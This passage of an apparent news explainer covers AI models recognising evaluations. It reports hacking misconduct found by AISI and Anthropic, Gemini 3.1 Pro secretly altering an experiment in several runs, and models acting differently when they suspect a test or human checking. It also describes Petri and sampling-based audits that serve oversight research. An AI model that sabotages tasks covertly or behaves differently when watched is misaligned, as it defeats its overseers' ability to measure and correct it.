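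XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found far less hacking misconduct in the models that came after Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In the four incidents from Anthropic's scan, the instructions described a simulation, and a model that takes its situation to be simulated may treat an attack as harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that chance could easily explain. Testers therefore can't assume that models behave worse in real use than in tests by some fixed amount.

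More realistic scenarios reduce the problem, and Anthropic has added 70 new scenarios to its audit tool, Petri, along with measures to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. Operators can also apply the exposure accounting used for the robotaxis to real work. They would count the tasks in which a model could have exceeded its permissions, separately for single agents and teams, and have people check a random sample. This avoids artificial scenarios, but a model may also behave differently if it notices that people are checking its work. The result would apply only to the model versions and tasks in the sample.
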